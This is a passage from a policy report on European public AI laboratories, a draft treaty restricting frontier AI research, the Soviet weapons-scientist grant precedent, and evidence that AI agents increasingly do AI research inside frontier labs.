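A follow-up paper, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), explains how the institution would be run. Programme directors would have five to seven years to pursue an ambitious goal. Some would give grants to outside teams, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. Others would lead in-house teams on work that is sensitive or needs many people in one place, such as training a large model. A board of government representatives, with votes partly weighted by what each country pays, would set the strategy and appoint an executive director. Two panels of outside experts would advise the board. Britain, Switzerland and Canada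 could join as founding members. No government has funded the plan.

### What governments have funded

The Commission's version is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it launched as a pilot in November 2025. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described RAISE as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". According to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*, RAISE has €107 million from the EU's research budget, and another €600 million is meant to give scientists access to planned "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI.

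RAISE mostly helps scientists in other fields use AI. Part of it supports research on AI itself, through a call for a consortium of [existing AI institutes]. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* gives the call's budget as €17 million, which would pay 34 people for a year at CFG's average. Researchers keep their current employers and pay scales. The Commission runs the scheme, and in June 2026 it began looking for scientists for an advisory board (ERA Portal Austria). In October, Nvidia, Mistral, Google DeepMind and others pledged in-kind resources, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

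Hoos and Irgens complain in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that such initiatives fall far short of what is needed. They are plainly right about the money, since the pilot's €107 million is about 0.3% of the budget CFG proposed. CFG was more diplomatic, suggesting in *RAISE the bar* that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of the larger laboratory. The Commission intends to develop RAISE further under the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

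The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory launched in Paris in December 2026, is a bigger step. It is a non-profit venture between governments and companies, with private commitments of €800 million over five years and computing time on public machines, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, which probably includes the private money, and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

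Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report, gives the computing time as 100 million GPU hours a year. If that is correct, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or 3% of the number in CFG's plan. The private money comes to €160 million a year, enough to employ 320 people at CFG's average cost per person if EFAI spent all of it on staff.

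| Version | Money | Computing | Who employs the researchers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | No agreed budget | "Google-scale" data centre | Existing centres and a new hub | Not built |
| CFG | €31.5 billion over three years | 200,000 superchips | Mostly the new laboratory | Not funded |
| RAISE | €107 million, plus €600 million for computing access | Time on shared machines | Their present institutions | Pilot under way |
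| EFAI | Over €1 billion | Perhaps 100 million GPU hours a year | Presumably the new laboratory | Launched, not yet operating |

### Hiring 3,000 people

Under CFG's proposal, staff would cost €1.5 billion a year, while chips, buildings, electricity and upkeep would cost about €9 billion. Staff would therefore account for only about a seventh of the total.

An average of €500,000 is roughly half of what Anthropic seems to spend per employee. But the average covers everyone from chief scientist to accountant, and CFG doesn't say how many of the 3,000 would be senior researchers. If 300 were, and the other 2,700 cost an average of €250,000 each, those 2,700 would take €675 million, leaving €2.75 million a year for each senior researcher. With 600 senior researchers, that would fall to €1.5 million each, and with 100 it would rise to €7.75 million.

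These would be serious offers even by the standards of frontier labs. Paying each of the 300 people another €1 million would cost €300 million a year, about 3% of the computing bill, so a government that has already agreed to buy the computers can also afford these salaries.

Ministers might not sign the contracts, because public employers rarely pay anyone €2.75 million and newspapers would report it. The laboratory would also have no shares to offer.

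European staff rules are a further obstacle. CFG wants to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for partnerships with industry, so that the laboratory can set its own salaries. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, has the same legal form but adopted restrictive hiring conditions, including nationality requirements. Petropoulos and colleagues cite EU auditors who found that EuroHPC had reached only 36 staff and blamed this partly on the difficulty of recruiting rare specialists. The founding regulation for a new laboratory would have to rule out such hiring conditions explicitly.

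Hiring speed matters as well as pay. CFG's laboratory would have to grow at a pace much closer to Anthropic's than to that of the UK AI Security Institute, which took almost three years to reach about 100 technical staff.

The laboratory wouldn't need to hire all 3,000 people at once. Its most important early hires would be the five directors and the leaders of three to ten programmes. Juijn and colleagues expect respected scientists to attract others, as Geoffrey Irving did in London. If the laboratory failed to hire a dozen excellent leaders, it probably couldn't hire the rest, whatever it paid. It could also try to win back Europeans who have left. By Juijn and colleagues' figures, 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, and more than 13% have gone to the United States.

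### Frontier computing for safety research

The best safety argument for the laboratory is that it would give independent researchers resources that only companies have now. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of its computing and staff spending for basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. A quarter of its superchips would be 50,000, whereas LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, could buy about 400 with all of its initial funding.

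Besides having more computing power, researchers in a public laboratory could, unlike the British institute's testers, watch their own model being trained and save copies along the way to find out when a dangerous behavior appeared. They could also publish failures and spend five years on a design that might never make money, whereas companies, in CFG's view, mostly copy each other's strategies.

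Such a public employer would also give people who stay at the labs more bargaining power, because an engineer like Dana could resign and still do frontier work without joining a competing company.

All this depends on the results being useful elsewhere. If the laboratory invents a way to inspect its own model, other developers may be able to use it on theirs. But if it invents a safer kind of model that is 30% less capable, companies will probably ignore it unless a law requires them to use it.

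CFG also proposes a unit in the laboratory to collect warnings about dangerous AI from companies and pass them to governments. The unit would be independent of regulators, so that companies wouldn't fear punishment for reporting an incident. But the laboratory would train rival models, and a company may be at least as reluctant to describe its problems to a competitor as to a regulator, so the unit probably belongs somewhere else.

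RAISE does much less for safety. Its working group on "trustworthy AI" focuses on openness, integrity and reproducibility in science, according to RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI*. These worthwhile aims have little to do with whether a very capable model will behave as intended.

### Another competitor

The same laboratory could make AI more dangerous by adding a well-funded developer to the race. Juijn and colleagues criticise American companies for racing each other to market and cutting corners on safety. Yet Petropoulos and colleagues want a laboratory that improves Europe's competitiveness from its first day and can one day make the world's most advanced AI systems more capable.

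They answer that Europe should look for different methods instead of trying to beat the Americans at theirs. It should also follow strict safety rules and set an example that others feel pressure to match. This is reasonable for the research programmes but less convincing for the large commercial models that CFG also wants to train, because the laboratory would be under some of the same pressure as a company. CFG suggests that governments borrow much of the money and that the institute be designed to pay for itself. Having to repay billions of euros would make it harder for a director to delay a profitable model by three weeks.

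The politicians who would pay for such a laboratory often talk about winning. At the end of the Paris meeting, Emmanuel Macron said Europeans were convinced "that we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. EFAI is partly meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, a sensible aim for a government but not a safety aim.

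How much the extra competition matters depends partly on where the laboratory's staff come from, and CFG hopes to recruit from both companies and universities. Hiring 300 senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would slow those companies down a little while the new laboratory caught up, whereas hiring them from universities would increase the total number of people doing frontier work.

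Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, has proposed a "CERN for AI" that would in principle avoid the problem by replacing competitors instead of joining them. As summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI*, one international project would centralise the training of frontier models, and restrictions on chip imports would help to enforce the arrangement. The countries that lead in AI would have to agree to this, whereas Europe can build CFG's laboratory by itself.

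A more modest safeguard would be to forbid the European laboratory from training any model more capable than the best ones already on sale. Safety researchers would still have large models to study, though they would discover new dangers later than the companies do. CFG would probably object that this gives up much of the economic benefit meant to justify spending €30 billion.

### Objections to the model

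The analogy with physics is weak in several ways. No company was competing with CERN to find the Higgs boson, which had no commercial value. An accelerator can last for decades, but Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years, so member states would soon face another very large bill. CFG largely accepts that the analogy is weak on organisation, which is why its proposal borrows more from DARPA than from CERN. Hoos and Irgens defend the CERN model for its independence, stability and collaboration. CERN's members commit to fund it for at least seven years, a guarantee that no frontier company can give its researchers.

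Critics also expect a European public body to be slow. CFG replies that EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. That is quick for a new institution, but starting one is much easier than building computing sites that need 470 megawatts for their equipment alone.

National rivalry is probably the more serious threat. Every country that pays will want a share of the buildings and jobs. When the European Medicines Agency had to leave London after the Brexit vote, ministers drew lots between Amsterdam and Milan. Compromise can also spread computing power too thinly. In 2024 Europe had eight shared supercomputers with about 32,000 AI chips in total, most of them from older generations. CFG proposes to keep the in-house researchers together and spread the outside grants across Europe, so that many countries get something. This might work, since grants are easy to divide,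 but the city with the laboratory would still get most of the prestige.

Unlike CERN, a laboratory that trained dangerous models could not safely publish all its results. CFG proposes dividing the work into an open tier and a protected tier. The protected tier would have staff integrity tests and a programme to detect insider threats. The laboratory would release weaker models openly, license stronger ones to approved firms, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own machines.

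The division is sensible, but it makes the laboratory somewhat less appealing. A professor who left a company to publish freely may dislike working under the same restrictions in Brussels. It is also hard to keep secrets in an institution with staff from thirty countries, and the planned defences would not at first withstand the most determined intelligence services.

### Computing without the job

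Governments can also give researchers computing time without requiring them to move. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers academics time on public and company machines, along with data and models. A federal task force had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, less than a tenth of CFG's proposed three-year budget.

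Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, wants Europe to take a similar route. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), he said the EU should make the most of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel". CFG answers that a single EuroHPC site could buy at most about 5,000 superchips, too few to train a frontier model.

Each is right about a different kind of research. If EFAI's 100 million GPU hours were split evenly among 100 university groups, each group could run about 114 chips all year. That is plenty for many experiments on how models work or fail, but far too little to train a rival to the leading models. This limit may be an advantage for safety, because the scheme would support independent research without creating another frontier developer. A funder could also reserve some of the hours for safety projects with very little administrative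 work.

Shared computing would change fewer careers than a laboratory would. It won't persuade many people to leave Anthropic, but it could keep some professors from joining, since lack of computing is one of the main reasons academics move to companies. Combined with a Choose Europe grant, it might bring a few researchers across the Atlantic. They would be free to publish and choose their own topics, but they would earn a university salary and still lack the large engineering teams that frontier research needs.

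## Treaties that would restrict AI research, and the precedent of redirecting weapons scientists

A treaty could make frontier AI research illegal almost everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. No government has adopted it, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents it as an example of what an agreement could look like. If the United States and China adopted it, thousands of highly skilled people might have to find other work. The closest precedent is a programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

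### Research the draft would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each with a veto. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict which model will reach that point, so the draft agreement limits the computation used in training. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the DeepSeek-R1 model needed, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

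Article VIII also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training models outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on computing
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to stop prohibited research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. So a professor at a state university who taught a prohibited training method could put her country in breach of the treaty.

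Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. Chinmayi Sharma's proposed licence would do nearly the reverse, regulating commercial products and exempting research.

The drafters restrict research because better methods would undermine the limits on computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips, running at half their top speed, would take about four years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of progress at the historical rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over five months.

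### What researchers would have to do, and what they would get

Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the forbidden areas, explain the limits and punish violations. The draft calls for penalties proportionate to the offence and strong enough to deter, but doesn't set a sentence. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

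To check that other countries comply, American and Chinese officials could interview people who once did restricted research or now work close to it. They could also monitor whether and where these people work, and place auditors in risky organisations such as former AI labs. A version of *Article IX* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, would add monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. The November draft leaves this out, and its research articles don't require anyone to get permission to travel, as China requires of some researchers.

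Whether governments could carry this out depends on how many people they would have to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 contributors credited on six models and an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would take 20 interviews per working day, which two large governments could easily manage. But the draft also covers people in adjacent areas. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing all of them annually would take 280 interviews per working day. The drafters think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, so officials could start with them, although it is hard to know who will be critical in five years.

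Interviews could also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a researcher from Hangzhou now works in Toronto and her parents still live in China. Chinese officials could question her about her work. The draft lets her "home state" oversee the interview but doesn't define the term, so if she is still a Chinese citizen, the observer might also be Chinese.

The draft is much more generous to whistleblowers. Governments would have to protect anyone who reports a violation, such as a secret training run, in good faith from dismissal, prosecution and other retaliation, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Confidentiality agreements that barred such reports would be void, so Dana, the engineer who might now face a lawsuit for disclosing a risk, could safely report a hidden project.

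Researchers who simply lost their jobs would get less. The treaty articles on research do not provide them with money, retraining or new jobs. Only the commentary discusses incentives, and it cites the programme for redirecting Soviet weapons scientists as a model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill with a similar aim in September 2026. It has not become law. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Anyone who tried to violate or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

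This is a more specific threat to individuals than anything in MIRI's draft, but the summary has nothing like the draft's other provisions on people, such as interviews, job monitoring and whistleblower protection. It also doesn't name forbidden research topics, because the ban applies to developing and deploying systems. The bill's supporters include some people who could be imprisoned under it, since several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

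The bill's summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. On a literal reading this seems right, because current models outperform most people at many tasks. Researchers who risk 20 years in prison need to know whether their current work would be illegal. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, instead opposes a ban that is permanent and that only one country adopts. He could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years.

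### Freedom of research and the boundary of forbidden work

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing would fail without such restrictions. They hope to do negligible damage to science outside AI. They also point out that governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory. In 1975, biologists who met at Asilomar in California voluntarily gave up certain dangerous genetic experiments.

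The drafters acknowledge that precedents show only that such rules are possible, not that they work. Some of the precedents they cite are discouraging. The US government used arms-export rules to hold back private cryptography until 1996, but strong encryption is now standard on phones. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule violates free speech. A rule against publishing AI methods would probably face the same free-speech challenge, and it would affect far more people.

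Forbidden work is also difficult to tell from permitted work, as Scher (2025) conceded in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the draft appeared. A technique that lets a medical model learn from fewer scans may also let a general model learn from less text, and safety research is similarly hard to classify.

Under the draft treaty, the research division would interpret the boundary, answer researchers' questions and revise the rules as AI changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the coalition's council approved it. This is better than freezing a definition written in 2025, but a project could be legal one month and forbidden the next. Governments should at least promise not to punish people for work they did before a change.

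For training runs above 10²² operations, the draft avoids some of these arguments by listing approved methods. Inspectors would only have to check whether a method is on the list, not whether it is dangerous. But a safety researcher with a new training method would have to get it approved before trying it at that scale.

Another objection is that a government could use its files on researchers, and its power to question them, against political opponents. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider it smaller than the risk on the current path, where one to ten people might control superintelligence. This may convince readers who expect superintelligence soon, though those who think it is decades away would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

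### The science centre in Moscow

If the treaty worked as intended, it would slow frontier AI more than any visa or fellowship would. But if a few countries didn't join, they could recruit the researchers it put out of work, and might supervise them less than their old labs did.

Western governments had a similar worry about Soviet weapons scientists after 1991. Salaries collapsed, and many institutes could not pay their staff. In 1996, employees of Chelyabinsk-70, Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, had gone without pay for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region.

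The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. The agreement took effect provisionally in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The founders wanted weapons scientists to stay at home rather than emigrate to countries trying to build such weapons, as Arms Control Association's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* explains. China's travel approvals have a similar aim, but the centre used grants.

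Scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the centre approved, financed and monitored them. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) counted 702 projects in the life sciences alone. The centre's funding covered salaries, equipment, supplies, travel and overheads, but only for participants from the former Soviet Union, according to *Los Alamos Science* (1996). Foreign partners had to find their own funding.

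By December 2017, the centre had paid $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists, according to an ISTC fact sheet. The grants were small, averaging about $7,500 per scientist over more than twenty years. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) reported that the centre's officials agreed the grants did not necessarily support people full time. A physicist could therefore have spent half the week on a civilian project and the other half on weapons. The assessment still considered the centre a success and urged the US government to fund it until at least 2003, according to the National Academies.

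### Asking scientists whether they would go

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed Russian scientists with knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons to study whether such programmes reduced the danger. One in five said they would consider working in a "rogue" state, meaning a hostile country that was seeking these weapons. Ball and Gerber still judged the Western programmes a success overall.

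The alarming one-in-five share counts scientists who would consider a job, which is very different from taking one. If a fifth of the 76,000 grant recipients had gone to rogue states, about 15,000 people would have left. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) found that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Many of those who would have considered a move probably never got an offer, or didn't want to take their children to a country like North Korea.

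A survey can also miss the most dangerous scientists, because someone who plans to sell nuclear secrets has a good reason to hide it, and one experienced bomb designer could do more damage than a hundred junior chemists. Answers about intentions also can't show what the grants achieved. Scientists who could write a successful proposal may already have had better prospects in Russia than those who couldn't, so they might have stayed without the money. Records of who left would be better evidence than survey answers.

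### Would grants work for AI researchers?

The obvious difference is pay. Anthropic spends $7,500 on an average employee in a little over two days. Matching that spending for all 5,000 people in the drafters' estimate would cost about $6 billion a year, nearly four times the $1.6 billion that a later ISTC fact sheet gives as the centre's total funding.

A fund would not have to match lab salaries. The Soviet scientists accepted small grants because their old employer had stopped paying them, and a treaty would similarly stop labs from offering frontier research jobs. Paying 5,000 researchers the UK AI Security Institute's top technical salary would cost just under $1 billion a year. Governments could afford that, and many of the 5,000 wouldn't need the money, because labs could still employ them while selling existing models and developing specialised ones.

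Governments would also have to find the researchers. The Soviet state knew who its weapons scientists were because it employed them, often in closed cities. AI researchers work for many companies in several countries. Officials could identify most of today's leading researchers from company records and the credits on published models, but they would miss a student who has an important idea in 2030.

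The largest difference is probably what a researcher can do after leaving. A nuclear physicist who moved abroad still needed plutonium or enriched uranium to make a bomb, and both are hard to produce in secret. An AI researcher needs chips, and the treaty would monitor large groups of them, but she could test a new training method on a few unmonitored ones. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice big secret projects, but they accept that work on alternatives to today's methods might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. A grant would give those people other work, but it wouldn't stop them from working on a forbidden idea in their spare time.

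The drafters also argue that most researchers want to obey the law and have a job. That is probably true, and it may matter more than the inspections. But a Russian physicist in 1996 mostly needed to feed a family, and a civilian grant helped with that. An AI researcher who believes her work will cure diseases may not be satisfied with a salary for doing something else, and a country outside the treaty could offer to let her continue.

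A fund for AI researchers should therefore pay for work they would find worthwhile, such as medical AI or better ways to check how chips are used. It should also pay for safety research, because the drafters suggest lifting the restrictions only after that field has had years of success. If only a fifth of the 5,000 chose safety research, that would still be 1,000 people, several times Olson's guess at how many now work on it full time.

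## Whether researchers stay a useful target as AI does more of the research

Visas, licences, exit controls and public jobs affect AI progress only if skilled people are scarce and progress depends on them. Both were safe assumptions when only people could do AI research. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, were doing a growing share of the work inside frontier labs.

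### Evidence from inside the labs

The most detailed figures come from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the coding agents its researchers use. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

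According to the September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company was then estimating success rates with an AI classifier, which judged how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with an unclear outcome. If the November figures use the same method, they depend on one AI system judging another's work. They also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, presumably because they thought an agent might manage them, so the 46% figure isn't the share of OpenAI's research that agents were doing.

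By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But researchers still decided which ideas to pursue, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports on a study of Anthropic by METR, an evaluation group. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing some fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

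The main estimate, 1.9 times the earlier rate, comes from an index of benchmark scores. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The public figures alone are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration. Outsiders also have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

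In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A few weeks later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October statement probably deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, though a lab's situation can change quickly.

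### How labour and computing combine

Economists often treat AI research as a process with two inputs, labour and computing. People or AI systems supply the labour by coming up with ideas and writing the code to test them, and computers run the tests. The two inputs are substitutes if a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and complements if the scarcer one limits how fast research goes.

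Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that the two are substitutes, but they came out as complements when the model allowed for the growing scale of frontier models. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), describes the evidence as mixed. The answer depends largely on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in a very large model.

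A model from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* supports a middle position. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the model treats software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, and ten times the labour makes it only 3.5 times as fast, because there aren't enough chips to test the extra ideas promptly. If a lab lost a tenth of its research labour to a visa rule or a rival, its progress would slow by about 6%.

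The same logic implies that AI must speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers must work four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace, and perhaps ten times by now because the easy ideas are running out. METR (2026) guessed about 3.5 times in a July note. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, adds that Anthropic probably could not have sped up this much by hiring any number of people, since a team of ten doesn't do ten times the work of one person. If she is right, AI has sped up one lab's research more than any visa policy could.

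Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's speed-up to AI. He argues that a lab with faster researchers would also buy more computing for their experiments, and that this computing accounts for much of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but training a model and running experiments are different uses of chips. The dispute is partly about what to count as AI's contribution, because the lab would have bought the extra chips in response to AI's help. It still matters for policy because, if experiments are the main limit on progress, a government that wants to slow a lab down should limit its research computing, as Tadepalli suggests.

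In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stayed fixed. They found that each one-point gain on a capability index from Epoch AI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents launched was 9%, though they saw signs that it was rising. Below 15%, a lab needs more researchers or more chips to keep accelerating, but once the figure passes that threshold, a hiring freeze would no longer be enough to stop the acceleration.

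### Valuable until replaceable

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks and assumes that the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. The tasks are complements, so a lab can't skip the ones its AI agents are bad at.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours and AI agents learn to do 90 of them. She can then finish ten projects in the time she used to spend on one, provided the lab has enough chips for the experiments. If she leaves, the lab loses ten projects instead of one. Once agents can also do the last ten hours, her departure no longer reduces the lab's output.

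AI could make a few researchers extremely important and later make researchers irrelevant, although people disagree about which of the two to expect. The evidence from late 2026 fits the first stage, with a few people directing many agents. That stage may be short, since OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### A few people directing many agents

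In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. By November the heaviest use had reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These figures suggest that some people direct far more AI labour than others, although spending doesn't measure importance, since an expensive run can produce nothing.

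China's travel approvals apply to named individuals, so they would work well if a few people directed most of the AI agents in its labs. If there were fifty such people and the government could identify them, it would need to control only fifty passports, and each would matter more than before. The approvals would also do more harm to safety. A researcher who directs a thousand agents is well placed to notice that something is going wrong, and hard to replace if she objects, but under the approvals she can't easily resign and take a job abroad.

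Senior staff at American labs can object more freely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist publicly called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

The UK AI Security Institute would find it harder to hire these people, because the labs would pay even more to keep them. It would also need them more, since someone has to judge whether a lab's account of its agents is believable. The institute's own staff can use agents too, which is an advantage.

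### AI replacing most researchers

If agents could do nearly all the research, the travel approvals would mostly stop people whose skills were losing value from leaving China. A shortage of computing power would be a much bigger problem for Chinese labs. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and confiscating passports does not narrow that gap. The approvals could still prevent some leaks for a while, but they would also keep discouraging students and returnees.

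Policies that begin with students would lose even more of their effect. Someone who starts a doctorate in the autumn of 2026 will probably finish around 2031, three years after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. A student visa or a Canadian research chair may still be a good idea for other reasons, but neither is likely to affect frontier AI in time if OpenAI is even roughly on schedule.

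Researchers would also lose most of their power to refuse. If Dana, the engineer who wanted three more weeks of testing, wouldn't approve a launch, her manager could ask AI agents to finish the job by Wednesday. A licence would help only if the law required a human signature, because the company would then need Dana's approval even if it didn't need her work. This is a point in favour of the Irish proposal for AI Architects, although thousands of agents would make an Architect's job even harder.

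The gap between the British institute's pay and the labs' would matter much less. The institute could spend more of its budget on computing and hire people mainly to decide what to test, check the results and answer to ministers. But it would still need permission to examine the labs' models.

Rules on computing would become more important as AI does more of the research, but a government that restricted only the most dangerous model might leave a lab doing almost as much research as before. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the reinforcement-learning work it analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, but about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. To slow the research as a whole, a government would have to limit all of a lab's research computing.

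### What a small public team could do

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, which would cost around £77,000 at the UK institute's top technical salary. It gave the public the best evidence so far on how fast a frontier lab is moving. METR also checked the company's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

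The METR team used AI mostly to analyse data. With better agents, the institute's hundred or so technical staff could plausibly do the work of a much larger organisation, though several things could prevent this. For example, they could run thousands of variations on an attack and read only the ones that succeed.

The most obvious constraint is money. If 100 people each used $600 of AI a day for 220 working days, the bill would be about $13 million a year (£10 million), which the institute could afford. At $7,000 a day, it would be $154 million (£115 million), more than the institute's annual budget even with the money promised in October. A lab that runs its own models doesn't have to pay list prices to use them.

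Companies sometimes let researchers use their models for free. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which companies sell AI use, and OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models. But inspectors who depend on free access can lose it if a company dislikes their findings.

A public team would also usually have weaker models than the labs it checks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that labs keep more powerful models for internal use and run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders. That number is rough, but labs do have a real advantage, and even METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

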